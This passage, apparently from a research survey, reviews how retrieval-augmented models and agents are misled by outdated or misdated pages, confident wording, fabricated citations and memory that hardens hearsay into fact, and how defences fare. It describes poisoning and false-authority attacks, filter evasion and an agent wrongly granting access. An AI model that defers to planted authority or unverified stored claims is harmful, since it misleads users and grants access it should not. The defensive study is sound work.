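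Developers have good reason to tell a model to trust retrieved documents, because its own knowledge may be out of date. Without retrieval, the 12 models in the main comparison correctly answered 61% to 90% of questions about recent medical reversals, compared with 88% to 100% for older ones. When the researchers supplied the up-to-date document with the same instruction to follow it, six open models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. An agent that distrusted all retrieved documents would lose those corrections.

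### Dates alone and explicit end dates

Ideally a model would rely on a document while it applies and stop when it expires. To measure this, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the earlier guidance ended. They gave a model the same old evidence twice and changed only the date on which it had to answer, once before the guidance expired and once after. If R(valid) and R(expired) are the shares of questions on which the model gives the old answer before and after that point, the second measure is

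G = R(valid) − R(expired).

A model that switches every time scores 1, while a model that always follows the document or always ignores it scores 0.

In one version of the test, the prompt gave only the dates of the evidence and the question. Two other versions also stated when the evidence stopped applying, in a sentence or a small table. All three used neutral instructions and offered the model a choice between the old and new answers.

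| Model | G, dates only | G, end date in a sentence | G, end date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B made the correct switch on 6 of the 50 questions. With an explicit end date, it made all 50. The two dates don't contain the answer, although Ahmed and colleagues read the result as a failure to apply information that the models already have. Guidance from 2015 may still apply in 2026, so a reader who has only the dates must already know about the change. The explicit versions supply that missing fact and leave the model to compare two dates. The large models can do that, so the harder job for a research agent is to find out when a rule ended.

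The researchers also examined the internal activations of the two large models, using up to 20 questions for each on which the date already had the expected effect. When they copied the activations at the question's date from one prompt into the other, the model's preferred answer shifted accordingly. Copying the activations at the evidence's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the attention heads involved (the parts of a model that combine information from different positions in the text) also helped the model compare ordinary numbers. The models therefore seem to treat an expiry date much like any other threshold.

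A model can recognize that a document is outdated and still follow it. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded, though it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated statements, it still failed 35 of the 53 questions it had originally answered correctly. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap between checking and answering with their misleading documents. In both cases the model made the judgement in a separate prompt, so the experiments don't show how it would answer with the label included in its prompt.

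### The date on which a crawler fetched the page

An agent's prompt may also contain the date when a search or crawling tool collected a page, which doesn't show when the page's content changed. A tool might fetch the newer version of an encyclopedia entry one day and an old copy the next, giving the old copy the later date.

In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two revisions of the same Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date. One pair concerned the ice hockey player Jordan Harris, whose team was the Columbus Blue Jackets in the 2024 revision and the Boston Bruins in the 2025 revision. The question asked for his team on July 16, 2025. The researchers assigned one revision a collection date of July 16 and the other July 17, then swapped the two dates. The correct answer was the Bruins under both assignments.

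Across 595 pages, five open models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older revision had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, mostly because it gave the older answer. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were told not to select by collection time.

The swap affected newer and stronger models much less, lowering the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points on those 128 pages. Letting Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering reduced its loss from 30.1 points to 11.1. The large losses also occurred only when the collection dates were close to the date in the question. When both collection dates were months later, the same kind of swap lowered scores by at most 6.2 points. Oh and colleagues chose these dates themselves, so the results don't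 show how often real search tools cause the problem.

Removing collection dates from the prompt is easy, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the revisions. On questions about the earlier date, supplying only the latest revision that existed at that time raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points over supplying both revisions without collection dates. This defence requires the system to identify the two texts as versions of the same page, and it can discard a later correction of an earlier mistake.

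### Ranking newer documents higher

A re-ranker can take dates into account before the model sees any documents. Ahmed and colleagues tested one that takes the four documents most similar to the question and gives each a score of

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording.

Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the index gets 0 and the newest gets 1. The last term adds 0.1 if the document contains wording about one version superseding another.

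Suppose the index runs from 2015 to 2025. A current page from 2025 has a similarity of 0.70, and an outdated page from 2020 has 0.80. Without the last term, the current page scores 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85, and the outdated one scores 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The year determines the order because relevant pages usually differ little in similarity.

Each question had one current document and two outdated ones in the index. With accurate dates, the share of answers that followed outdated evidence or were otherwise not current fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points:

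| Questions and model | Ordinary retrieval | With the re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The smallest of the four improvements could be due to chance. More than half of the answers still failed in every case. Judging by the published counts, though, these rates include questions the model would have missed without any document, so they aren't comparable with P. In a simpler test, where the current document had the correct date, a recency rule cut failures from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model. The researchers don't treat those zeros as a realistic estimate.

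Existing re-rankers handle changing facts poorly. An, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 19 of them in *FRESCO* on questions such as who coaches Tottenham Hotspur. They matched dated facts from Wikidata with old and new revisions of Wikipedia pages. Each question came with one passage that gave the current answer and 50 that did not. Some of the 50 were outdated, and others came from the current page but were about something else. All passages carried a date.

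When a re-ranker placed wrong passages above the right one, 84% to 98% of those passages were outdated. This partly reflects the make-up of the test, since even a random ranking would produce a high percentage if most of the 50 wrong passages were outdated. The re-rankers still often ranked the right passage near the top. A GPT-4o re-ranker, for example, put it in the top five for 99% of the questions that explicitly asked for the latest fact, but its average score was about the same as if it had always ranked that passage second. An agent that reads the top five passages would then receive the current answer, probably with an outdated one above it.

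The wording of a question also affected scores. The strongest re-ranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66.3 out of 100 when the question explicitly asked for the most recent fact and 58.5 when it implied this only through the present tense.

An and colleagues then used a language model to improve this re-ranker's instructions. Over several rounds, the model diagnosed ranking errors, rewrote the instruction to correct them, and combined instructions that did well on different tasks. The table compares two of the resulting instructions with TempRALM, an earlier method that adds a recency score to similarity. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100 when the right passages always come first.

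| Method | Facts that change | Facts that don't change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Instruction tuned for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Balanced instruction | 77.7 | 61.0 |

TempRALM's recency score lowered performance by about 20 points on facts that don't change. The test was harsh because the researchers gave those questions and passages random dates, which turned the recency score into noise. Even so, the balanced instruction produced the same gain on changing facts without lowering performance on the others, which suggests that a re-ranker should consider the date only when it is relevant to the question.

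### Stores that keep track of versions

A system with its own document store can record which version each passage belongs to. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) does this for technical documentation. A language model reads the first pages of each document to find its title and version, and the system then groups each document's versions in order. It also records what changed between versions, using published change logs or comparing the texts. When a user asks about a particular version, the system searches only the passages from that version.

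On 100 questions about 34 software documents, this raised accuracy from 58% to 90% with DeepSeek-R1 70B. Accuracy on questions about a specific version rose from 55% to 100%. The benefit depended on the model, because the model has to read the version labels and interpret the question. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 53% to 79%, and with Llama 3 8B only from 47% to 55%.

Building the index took 186,000 tokens, $0.17 and 25 minutes. GraphRAG, a system that extracts a network of entities and relationships from the text, took 2.97 million tokens, $6.67 and more than five hours. A plain store would be cheaper than either, since it needs no language model to build its index. The documents in this test came from four well-organized collections with version numbers, which most web pages lack.

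SmartVector, the system that Xu proposes, can handle documents without version numbers if someone records when they apply. Each stored passage has an optional start and end date, a confidence value based on its source, and links to related passages, including the one it replaces ("replaces" is one of several relations that relation gating uses). When a new version arrives, the system marks the old one as deprecated but keeps it for questions about the past. It scores a passage as

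0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × time + 0.25 × confidence + 0.15 × links.

The time score is 0.05 if the question's date falls outside the passage's validity period. Otherwise it is 2^(−a/30), where a is the passage's age in days, so it halves every 30 days.

Xu tested the system on 60 invented company policies, each with four versions. On questions about the current policy, the share of outdated top results fell from 35.0% with ordinary retrieval to 13.3%. On questions about a past date, accuracy rose from 1.7% to 70.0%. Most of the gain came from the time score. Removing the confidence value improved the results further and cut the share of outdated top results to 1.7%, because that value favored documents from official sources, which were often older. The test used artificial policies, a simple word-based retriever and a single random seed, so it is weak evidence about real collections.

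The formula also gives low scores to old policies that are still in force, a flaw that the short test could easily hide. A policy still in force 130 days after its creation has a time score of 2^(−130/30), or just under 0.05, which is lower than the score for an expired policy. Most laws and medical guidelines last much longer than that. A system could avoid this by using the validity period to exclude expired passages, without lowering the scores of old ones that still apply.

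### When the newest page is wrong

A preference for recent pages helps anyone who publishes a false one. In SmartVector's formula, a low source rating doesn't necessarily offset the advantage of being recent. Suppose a five-day-old chat message contains a false rumour, while a 60-day-old official policy document is still in force. Both are equally similar to the question, and neither has links or user feedback. The system initially gives the policy document a confidence of 0.90 and the chat message 0.30, but it also halves both values every 30 days.

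| | Rumour, 5 days old | Policy, 60 days old |
|---|---|---|
| Time score | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Confidence after decay | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Total from time and confidence, after weighting | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The rumour ranks first by a clear margin. Xu tested such cases by adding recent chat messages with wrong values to the benchmark. On questions about those policies, SmartVector and ordinary retrieval both scored 61.9%. A version that used only similarity and time scored 71.4%, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 21 questions, so the difference would be only two answers.

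A page can also look newer than it is. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, point out that most page updates are minor, such as fixing a typo, yet they reset the page's date. The researchers tested the effect of dates by adding invented ones to search passages without changing the text. They gave the top-ranked passage the oldest date, 1926, and the passage in 100th place the newest, 2025. All seven models they tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, moved passages with newer dates up the list. The average shift was two to five places, but one passage moved 95. Four of the models also chose between pairs of equally relevant passages. Putting an old date on the passage a model preferred and a new date on the other reversed up to 25% of choices on average.

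FRESCO seems to show the opposite, since its re-rankers favored outdated passages, but the two tests differed. Fang and colleagues kept the text the same and spread the dates over a century, whereas an outdated passage in FRESCO could match the question's wording better than the current one. Together the results suggest that a date can sway a re-ranker when the text is the same and the date shouldn't matter, but can fail to outweigh a close match in wording when the matching passage is outdated.

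The more a re-ranker relies on dates, the more easily false dates can mislead it. If someone swaps the years in the earlier example, the outdated page scores 0.90 and the current page 0.60. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied incorrect dates, their re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four fields, which was worse than ordinary retrieval. When they removed the dates, the re-ranker's effect on the final answers ranged from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of about one point, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

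Even accurate dates can't identify a false page among current ones. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about invented company facts and gave models a mixture of correct, outdated, false and irrelevant documents. Only the date showed that a document was outdated. With ordinary generation, three small models answered 11% to 18% of the questions correctly when given five documents and 7% to 11% when given ten. These scores don't separate mistakes caused by outdated documents from other mistakes.

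The researchers' defence compares the documents as the model writes. The model first judges whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. For each new word, the defence combines that judgement with how confidently the model can continue from each document, then shifts the answer toward the document with the highest combined score and away from the one with the lowest. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 17.8% to 21.5% with five documents and from 10.6% to 13.0% with ten. The extra computation grows with the number of documents, since the model processes each one separately at every step. The small gain is unsurprising, because an outdated document can contain a complete and confident answer, and neither score measures whether that answer still applies.

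An explicit validity period removes the need to guess dates, but it has to be true. Sobhani and colleagues included 116 questions that began by stating the wrong version of a customs rule. Even with the official documents in the prompt, no model answered more than 27.6% of them correctly. When a search supplied the official clauses and the researchers placed them above the false statement, the best score was 25.1%. The models that switched reliably in the test with explicit end dates might therefore switch just as readily to a wrong answer if the end date were false. Where an official register records when a rule starts and ends, a system can take the dates from there so that a web page's author can't set them.

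## Confident wording and references that lend a page false authority

A page can also make a model more likely to accept a claim by stating it assertively, naming an authority or attaching a reference. This influence is called confidence pressure. For example, where an honest page says that a filter jug "may reduce lead", another could say that the jug removes lead, add that a professor of toxicology has confirmed it, or attach a reference such as "(Smith et al., 2021)". These changes take only a few keystrokes and add no measurements.

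Some deference is reasonable, because a real professor's opinion or a real study would be worth something. The agent, however, usually has only the page's word that either exists. (References that an agent writes into its own report fail in other ways.)

Most experiments on confident wording and references put a wrong answer into a note in the prompt or a message from the user, so that researchers can change one phrase and keep everything else the same. Fewer use retrieved documents, and the effects in those experiments look smaller and less consistent.

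### Changing one phrase at a time

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) took 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. Each prompt then included a note giving the model's most likely wrong answer. The note was attributed to another participant, the organiser of the session or a named professor of the subject, and either stated the answer flatly or offered it as a guess.

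Without a note, the model got 0.9% of the questions wrong. A hedged note from a participant, placed after the answer options, raised the error rate to 6.6%, and an assertive note from the organiser in the same place raised it to 49.9%. The notes differed in both speaker and tone, so Ni also varied each one separately. The table shows the rise in errors, averaged over three positions in the prompt.

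| Change to the note | Note alone | Note with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive instead of hedged | 16 points | 27 points |
| An authority instead of a participant | about 10 points | about 25 points |
| Organiser instead of professor | under 2 points | under 2 points |

Tone mattered at least as much as the speaker, and it hardly mattered which authority signed the note.

The harm a note did depended on its position in the prompt. A note alone did the most harm after the answer options, just before the model answered. A note with a false argument did the most harm before the question, where it produced 67.2% errors, compared with 40.4% after the options. Developers can choose where retrieved text goes in a prompt, but putting it before the question makes a bare claim less harmful and an argument more harmful. Ni tested only one model, with its extended reasoning switched off,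 and other models differ widely in how readily they defer.

### How strong the source sounds

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions with an added note crediting a wrong answer to a "verified source". Seven of the models switched to the wrong answer on between 44.7% (GPT-5.4) and 87.5% (Grok-4.20) of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched on only 0.6%.

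They then varied the note's wording for five open models. In all five, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a strong mention of a verified source changed the most, but the order of the two wordings in between varied. Gemma-4's answers were wrong about 13% of the time after a hedged suggestion and 21% after an assertive one, but 66% after a weak mention of a verified source and 67% after a stronger one.

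A user's claim of expertise influenced some models much less than the verified-source note did. The note raised GPT-5.4's share of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found something similar in 14 open models and 42,000 factual questions. Whether users described themselves as experts changed accuracy by at most two points, but how confident they sounded and whether they attributed the answer to someone else did matter. Crediting a wrong answer to an unnamed outside expert lowered average accuracy by 16 points. A retrieved page resembles that outside expert more than it does the user, so training a model not to flatter its users may do little to protect a research agent.

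Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, kept the wrong option fixed and changed who was said to have chosen it. Across four models, a note saying that a subject expert had chosen it overturned 41.1% of answers that had been correct without a note, compared with 12.5% for a note saying that the majority had. They also tried stating how often the source was right, as a percentage.

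| Model | Expert | Majority | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 9.6% |

Gemma and Claude sensibly discounted a source described as unreliable, but an attacker can simply write in a higher reliability figure. Qwen followed a source about equally often whether it was described as usually wrong or usually right.

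These models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Four fifths of the questions were in Indian languages, where Claude, Gemma and Qwen generally changed correct answers more often than in English. Averaged over four kinds of source, Claude changed 3.8% of its correct answers in English and 20% to 24% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. A model that ignored experts would lose the benefit of correct notes. Accuracy was 49.2% without a note and 84.9% with a note saying that an expert had chosen the right option.

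### A reference attached to the claim

The largest experiment on references, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026), found that their effect is more complicated than making a model accept a claim. It attached real or fabricated citations to 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. A judge model that had the right answers marked which replies were false. For true claims, a fabricated citation raised the error rates of all seven models by 3.2 to 22.3 points.

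| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Rise over no citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 points | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 points | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 points | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 points | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 points | More errors |
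| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 points | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 points | No clear change |

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as denial under the pressure of authority. That description fits poorly, because the citation was attached to the true claim and a model that deferred to authority would have accepted it. The last two columns suggest that a citation made Llama, GPT and Claude more likely to reject any claim, which reduced errors on false claims but increased them on true ones. Only the Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on false claims, as expected if the citation lent those claims authority. The judge may also have marked some replies as false because they repeated a fabricated reference along with a true claim.

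The models were most vulnerable on general knowledge, where error rates on true claims with a fabricated citation reached 77.9% for Llama and 77.4% for Claude. Fabricated citations had the least effect on legal claims, and that effect often wasn't statistically significant. The match between claim and citation mattered in law too. DeepSeek made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with legal citations and 35.7% of those with citations from another field.

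The journal's prestige made almost no difference. Error rates varied by at most 3.7 points across the four prestige levels, with no steady rise or fall. A filter that trusts references to famous journals would therefore not correct an existing bias in these models, and it would give attackers a reason to cite those journals.

A reference can also make a model worse at telling a valid correction from a false one. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, had simulated users dispute the answers of seven models, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. If H is the share of right challenges that a model accepts and F the share of wrong ones, its ability to discriminate between them is

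d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives in equally often to both scores 0, however stubborn or compliant it is.

GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Ministral 3 gave in more readily when the user named a textbook they couldn't consult than when the user simply disagreed. Naming the textbook also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The GPT-6 models did best under every kind of pressure, with d′, a measure of this ability, between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations.

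More forceful wording added little, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in. Ni's result on tone may still be compatible with this, because Ni compared a guess with a flat statement, whereas the users in this test were already making flat statements. Removing a hedge may have a large effect even if adding emphasis to an unhedged claim does not.

### From notes to retrieved documents

When Kumar and Chopra moved the same endorsement of a wrong answer from an inserted note into a block labelled as a retrieved document, the share of wrong answers fell by 19 to 44 percentage points but remained high.

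| Model | Inserted note | Retrieved document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.4% | 70.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 89.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.9% | 41.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.7% | 64.0% |

These rates include questions the models would have missed anyway, and the two OLMo models answered fewer than 80 questions each. The document block came before the user's message, which may explain some of the difference. No other documents contradicted the endorsement, so the test was easier for an attacker than a normal search would be.

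Source labels still matter when two documents disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the profession of an invented person. Using tables removed any difference in tone. The researchers measured how adding a source to each table changed the probability of an answer. Every model favored information with a source over information without one, and 11 of the 13 preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All the sources were invented, so the models were responding only to plausible names. Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

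The main contrary evidence comes from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), which tested older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, on pairs of real web paragraphs with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. Adding references or more confident wording had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

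One possible reason for the difference is that those paragraphs averaged 365 words and already contained arguments, so a reference or a confident phrase was a small part of what the model read. In the experiments with notes, the model had almost no other information. Newer research agents do seem to respond to how a document is presented. Zhu and colleagues found that false documents styled as research papers succeeded more often than those styled as social media posts. But changing the style of a whole document changes more than its tone, and the effect of tone alone on a current agent that reads several competing pages is still largely unmeasured.

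The effect of false authority also depends on the claim. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B) to rate 12 health claims, then challenged each rating with a counterclaim. They varied the counterclaim's source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. Ratings of overstated or absolute claims moved more than ratings of clearly false ones, which moved little. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source was enough to produce a larger shift. Each model wrote its own counterclaims, so differences between models are hard to interpret, but the results suggest that false authority is most useful to an attacker who exaggerates something partly true, such as how much lead a filter removes.

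### How memory turns hearsay into fact

An agent that works over many steps can't keep everything it reads in its prompt, so it often saves a shorter version, which can lose a hedge from the original page. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to extract facts from conversations and store them. Kwon tried five wordings of a tentative remark that a user called Alice had been promoted, and both products rewrote all five as a flat statement that she was an administrator. With mem0, four different extraction models made the same change in at least four of the five cases.

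A second agent then used the stored statement, which overstated Alice's clearance, to decide whether to grant her access to computer systems. To find out what influenced this agent's decisions, Kwon put different versions of the false claim directly into the prompts of five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B). When the claim was a flat statement, each of the five wrongly granted 81% of requests, a figure set by the mix of requests in the test. When the claim was that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the share fell to between 0% and 40%.

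Adding "reportedly" gave almost no protection. Four models granted 81% of requests, the same as for the flat statement, and Llama granted 68%. Zep, a store that tracks relationships and changes over time, had a similar weakness. It turned rumours into flat facts in 11 of 12 tests and claims attributed to someone in all 12, though it never did this with "probably" in 12 tests.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to confidence and ignore the source, because crediting the claim to an official "system of record" produced no more wrong grants than the flat statement alone. But the flat statement already produced the maximum number of wrong grants, so the test could not have shown an increase. The agent also had no other information about Alice's clearance, whereas the models in the trivia experiments had to abandon an answer they already knew.

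This failure can happen without an attacker. When Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that never reached the store, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The stored fact was out of date and lacked the wording that might have raised doubts about it. Research agents that condense pages into notes do something similar, but Kwon tested only decisions about access and budgets.

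### Rewriting the text or keeping its hedges

One defence against an assertive page is to rewrite it in neutral wording before the model reads it. Few tests of this exist. The closest is in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), where the attack kept 76.8% to 97.5% of its original success rate after the documents were paraphrased. For example, an attack that worked on 80% of questions without the defence would still work on 61% to 78%. The poisoned page acknowledged the accepted answer and presented the false one as an authoritative correction, and a paraphrase preserves that framing.

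The paraphrasing wasn't designed to remove claims of authority, so a more aggressive rewriter might do better, but it would also remove useful information. A genuine notice that a certificate has been withdrawn has the same form as a false correction, and a hedge or the name of a real study can help a model judge a claim. A stricter design keeps the raw text away from the answering model.

Changing only the format of a reference would lose less. In Khurana and colleagues' tests, opening a sentence with "According to" and the full source was among the two riskiest formats for five of seven models. Giving only an author and year was the safest format for six. The average effect differed by 4 to 17 points between formats. The tests used single claims in a prompt, and nobody appears to have tried changing the format of references in retrieved pages.

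For memory, Kwon instructed the fact-extraction model to preserve hedges, attributions and signs of age. The table compares this with three other measures. Its last column shows how often the agent passed a decision to a person even though the stored information was correct.

| Measure | Wrong grants | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| "Unverified" label on the stored claim | 18% to 77%, against 77% without it | 0% to 74% |
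| Instruction to distrust the stored claim | 0% | 100% |
| Instruction to preserve hedges when storing | 10%, against 45% without it | 0% |
| Official directory to check against | 0% | 0% |

The label had no effect on two of the five models, and the instruction to distrust memory worked only because the agent stopped making decisions. Preserving the hedges did no harm when the original statement was confident and correct. For hearsay, it raised referrals from 35% to 70%, which is probably the right outcome but takes someone's time. The directory worked best, though Kwon made it reliable by design and tested it with only three models.

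Storing the original text verbatim kept every hedge, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on it. The other four models still granted 72% of requests. Adding an "unverified" label cut this to between 2% and 6% for three of them, but Qwen2.5-72B still granted 72%. An adaptive attacker can get around verbatim storage by stating a false claim without a hedge, since the store will preserve that wording too.

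### Making the model harder to persuade

Basta and colleagues instructed models to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived re-examination. When a user claimed authority, the instruction cut Llama 3.3 70B's acceptance of wrong challenges from 97% to 11%, but it also cut acceptance of right ones from 99% to 38%. Those rates give a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.9, still well below what the GPT-6 models achieved without the instruction. For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction reduced acceptance of both kinds of challenge without improving discrimination.

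Letting a model answer before it reads the advice has a similar drawback. Ni tested this on questions that Qwen3.5-27B got right only some of the time. A wrong note overturned 27.6% of its correct answers, but just 1.9% when the prompt first repeated the model's own reasoning and answer. However, repeating them also meant that a correct note fixed only 23.3% of its wrong answers, down from 80.2%. A research agent that drafted its answer before searching might likewise hold on to outdated knowledge.

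Kumar and Chopra altered the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They averaged the difference between activations with and without an endorsement from a source, which gave a direction v of length 1. They then removed that direction from each activation h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

On trivia questions with a wrong endorsement, the method cut the share of answers that followed it from 42.7% to 5.2% for Qwen3.5-27B. The effect was smaller for GPT-OSS-20B (59.9% to 44.0%), OLMo-3.1-32B (83.4% to 64.0%) and OLMo-2-32B (82.8% to 53.3%), and Gemma-4 hardly changed. The researchers found no loss on two general tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the samples were so small that losses of 6 to 14 points could have gone undetected. They didn't test whether the altered models could still use information from a correct source. The method also requires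 access to the model's internals, so developers who use a commercial model through its public interface can't apply it.

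## Filtering sources before the model answers

Source filtering removes or down-weights suspicious documents before the model reads them, so the model can still use the rest. Unlike instructions that make a model harder to persuade, filtering doesn't make it harder to correct. But most filters can't check facts and instead rely on a page's origin, wording or resemblance to other pages, any of which can make a legitimate page look suspicious.

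### Where a page comes from

An organization with its own document store can refuse anything that a trusted office hasn't signed. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, designed such a system for US government agencies. When a document arrives, the system strips out hidden text and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The publisher's digital signature covers the hash, the publisher's name and the time. The system blocks new documents without a valid signature and gives each source a trust value t, from 1.0 for the Federal Register to 0.1 for older unsigned material. It then ranks documents by

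similarity × t^α,

where α sets how much trust counts. With α = 1, an unsigned page with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.09, while an agency page with a similarity of 0.70 and a trust value of 0.8 scores 0.56. For legal and medical questions, the system excludes every source with a trust value below 0.8.

Patil tested this defence on 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Signatures alone stopped outsiders and forgers. Insiders with valid keys succeeded as often as they did with no defence, on 8% of questions, or 11% when they adapted to the defence. Patil therefore added checks on new documents, including one that flags a document if it covers the same subject as an authoritative one without closely matching it. With these checks, no attack that added a new document succeeded.

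Insiders who changed a single number in each of 20 existing documents did better. They succeeded on 17.5% of questions because the extra checks skip anything already in the collection. Patil suggests recording every document's hash at deployment, which would expose silent edits. But an insider with the authority to sign updates could still sign a false one.

The system adds only about 10 milliseconds per question, and Patil reports no false positives. However, the only new documents in the test appear to have been attacks. A genuine update to a rule would also resemble the old version without matching it, so the same check might well flag the update. Patil simulated the signatures, and most government documents don't yet have real ones.

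Most web pages have no signature either, so a research agent has to estimate how far to trust them. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) describes AuthGR, a system that computes an authority score from a page's text and a screenshot showing its layout and ad density. But attackers can copy a site's appearance. The Doppelganger influence operation created more than 700 fake news sites that imitated the designs of real ones.

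Mochizuki and Noguchi classify publishers by how hard it would be for an outsider to put content on their sites. Two language models classify each publisher from its web address and domain registration, and a person settles any disagreement. Social platforms and self-owned sites have a low barrier, news media and companies a medium one, and universities and governments a high one. A political party's own site counts separately as a primary source for questions about that party.

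In May 2026, researchers collected 3,861 answers about American and Japanese political parties from three search assistants. At most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations went to low-barrier sites, compared with 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's in the United States and 17.2% in Japan. The WARP study found a similar gap between the two companies' research agents. Exposure also depended on the subject. When Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 answered questions about the Republican Party, less than 1% of their citations went to the party's own sites, while the share was about 20% for the other American parties.

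These figures measure exposure, not how often an attack would succeed. They suggest that dropping every low-barrier site would remove about an eighth of Gemini's American citations and almost none of GPT-5's. A high barrier doesn't make a publisher reliable. Outsiders can't easily edit a filter manufacturer's website, but the manufacturer has the most to gain from a false claim about lead. Scoring whole domains will also miss a planted comment on a reputable site.

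### How predictable the wording is

A filter can also look for text that seems unnatural. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to word i after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter runs a small model such as GPT-2 over each page and removes pages above a threshold, for example the value that only 1% of clean pages exceed.

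A perplexity filter can catch the garbled strings that some attacks add to make a page rank higher. It fails against fluent false text, which language models can now write easily. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that a perplexity filter lowered the success rate of PoisonedRAG's simpler attack only from 62% to 60% when GPT-4o-mini answered the questions.

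A perplexity filter can still look excellent when tested on clumsily written attacks. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested one on the passages released with PoisonedRAG, and it missed every one. It missed only 6% of the medical passages they generated from a template, but 36% after they padded those passages with ordinary medical prose. The filter took about half a second per question on an ordinary processor.

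### Groups of suspiciously similar passages

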